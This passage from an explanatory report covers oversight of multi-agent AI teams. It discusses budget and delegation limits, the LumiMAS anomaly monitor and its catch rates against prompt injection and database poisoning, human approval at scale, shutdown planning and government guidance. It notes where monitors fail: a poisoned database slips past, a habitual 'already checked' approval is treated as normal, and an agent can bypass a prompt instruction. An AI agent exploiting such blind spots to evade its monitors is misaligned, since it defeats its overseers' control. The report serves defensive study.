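A spending limit restricts the damage without fixing its cause, and a large team can do a lot before the money runs out. Limits on delegation act earlier, by keeping the team small. If every agent can start three helpers, four rounds of delegation produce 121 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81), while one round produces only four. Another option is to make each agent divide its budget among its helpers, so that starting more of them never increases the total budget.

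A retry limit stops an endless loop but doesn't prevent duplicate payments. If the refund team's payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent limited to three attempts can still pay the customer three times. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the case number and reject any repeat payment.

### Monitoring the whole team with LumiMAS

A monitor watches for problems that no single agent would notice. Solomon and colleagues built LumiMAS to do this without having a language model read every message.

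LumiMAS records when each agent starts and finishes, which tools it uses and every call it makes to a language model. One neural network learns the normal pattern of measurements such as running time and token use, and another learns the normal pattern of meaning in the agents' text. Each network compresses the record of a run and then reconstructs it. Because the networks were trained only on normal runs, they tend to reconstruct unusual ones badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. A third network combines what the first two have learned.

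After an alarm, one language model classifies the problem and can dismiss the alarm as harmless. Another model traces the problem to the agent that introduced it.

The researchers collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each application for training and testing. Each test set had 200 runs, half of them with a failure. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The table shows the combined network's results before the language models reviewed any alarms.

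| Failure | Failures caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answer | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request (three attacks) | 84% | 24% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% |

Solomon and colleagues report that LumiMAS caught 76.8% of failures on average and flagged 26.7% of normal runs. These averages count attacks through user requests three times. Weighting the five kinds of failure equally changes the figures to 74% and 28%.

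On the poisoned database, the combined network did slightly worse than guessing. The network that used only meaning caught 71% of those failures and flagged 28% of normal runs. This makes sense because the attack changes what the agents read more than how they work. GPT-4o caught 89% of the failures with about as many false alarms, and it was also much better than LumiMAS at detecting bias.

LumiMAS took 0.06 seconds per decision on average, while the fastest alternative based on a language model took more than eight seconds. Training takes about an hour on an ordinary processor. But replacing a tool can require retraining, so a company that changes its agents often would also need to keep collecting new normal runs for training.

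False alarms are the main obstacle to using LumiMAS. Half of the test runs contained failures, but a working team would hopefully fail much less often. Suppose 100 of a team's 10,000 runs fail. At its average detection and false-alarm rates, LumiMAS would catch 77 of them and flag 2,643 normal runs, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. In tests, the language model that reviews the alarms removed about 60% of the false ones. At that rate, more than 1,000 false alarms would remain, alongside at most 77 real ones.

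A company could still use LumiMAS to choose which runs to review more closely. Letting it stop the refund team automatically would be a bad idea, because more than a quarter of honest customers might have to wait.

LumiMAS was not designed to find failures of verification, such as an agent that approves a wrong result. Its tests don't include a team in which every agent works properly but a message omits something important. The monitor also learns from the team's usual behavior. If the finance agent in the hypothetical office already approves every order marked "already checked", the monitor will treat this as normal, and it may raise an alarm when the agent starts checking those orders itself.

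### Can human approval keep pace?

A person can stop a mistake that every automatic control has missed, but agents work much faster than people. If a team handles 10,000 requests a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each, the reviews take about 167 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Richard and colleagues argue that a human operator's presence does not guarantee oversight.

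The usual reply is that people need to approve only the steps that matter most, such as irreversible ones. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, applied this idea to its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles password resets and other simple requests, which make up 60% of the total, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

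The reply is right about password resets, but reversibility alone isn't enough to decide which refunds a person should approve. Every successful refund request ends in a payment that may be hard to recover, so by that test a person would have to approve them all. The shop has to consider the amount as well. It might let the agents pay refunds of up to $100 and send larger or disputed ones to a person. It also needs a daily limit on the total, since 1,000 mistaken refunds of $40 would cost $40,000 without any reaching a reviewer.

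Dayos still needs people for 40% of its requests, which limits how much labour selective approval saves. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences. The case study shows that a company can organise work this way, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the engineers catch the agent's mistakes.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject proposals and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves 300 refunds an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each and probably isn't checking the orders. IMDA also recommends enforcing approval in software where possible, because an agent can forget or bypass an instruction in its prompt. For example, the payment system should block a large refund until a person has approved it, even if the agent treats the refund as already approved.

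Shutting down a team of agents takes more planning than shutting down one, because background jobs may continue and messages already in a queue may start new work. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs addresses how quickly they can be stopped, but a company also has to decide what to stop first. For the refund team, freezing payments first would prevent further losses while someone works out which agent is at fault. Honest customers would have to wait for their refunds, and the shop would still have to recover any money it had already paid out.

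### Official advice and binding rules

The official guidance on agent teams is mostly advice. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the Singapore framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A shop therefore could not avoid responsibility for a wrongful payment by blaming the payment agent.

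Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. The update added risks specific to agent teams, including miscoordination, conflict and collusion. IMDA asks organisations to limit what agents can do, make particular people responsible for them, and test and monitor them. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says the January version already called for testing the whole workflow and the agents as a team. That advice is consistent with the evidence that tests of single agents miss many team failures.

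IMDA names memory poisoning, misuse of tools and agents gaining excessive privileges as common threats. For a fuller list, it refers readers to *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. These threats mainly concern attackers, so a company that used only a list of attacks could easily overlook failures that involve no attacker, such as the stock agent that did not report a delivery.

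The six cybersecurity agencies are more cautious than IMDA. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, they ask organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued further advice, which includes monitoring agents live and having a way to halt them. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the directorate also recommends increasing agents' autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

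Under IMDA's framework, agents on a refund team could make payments if the company judged the risk acceptable and limited it. The agencies' advice, read strictly, would keep agents away from customers' payment details. The agents could still sort the emails and draft a decision, but a person would send the money.
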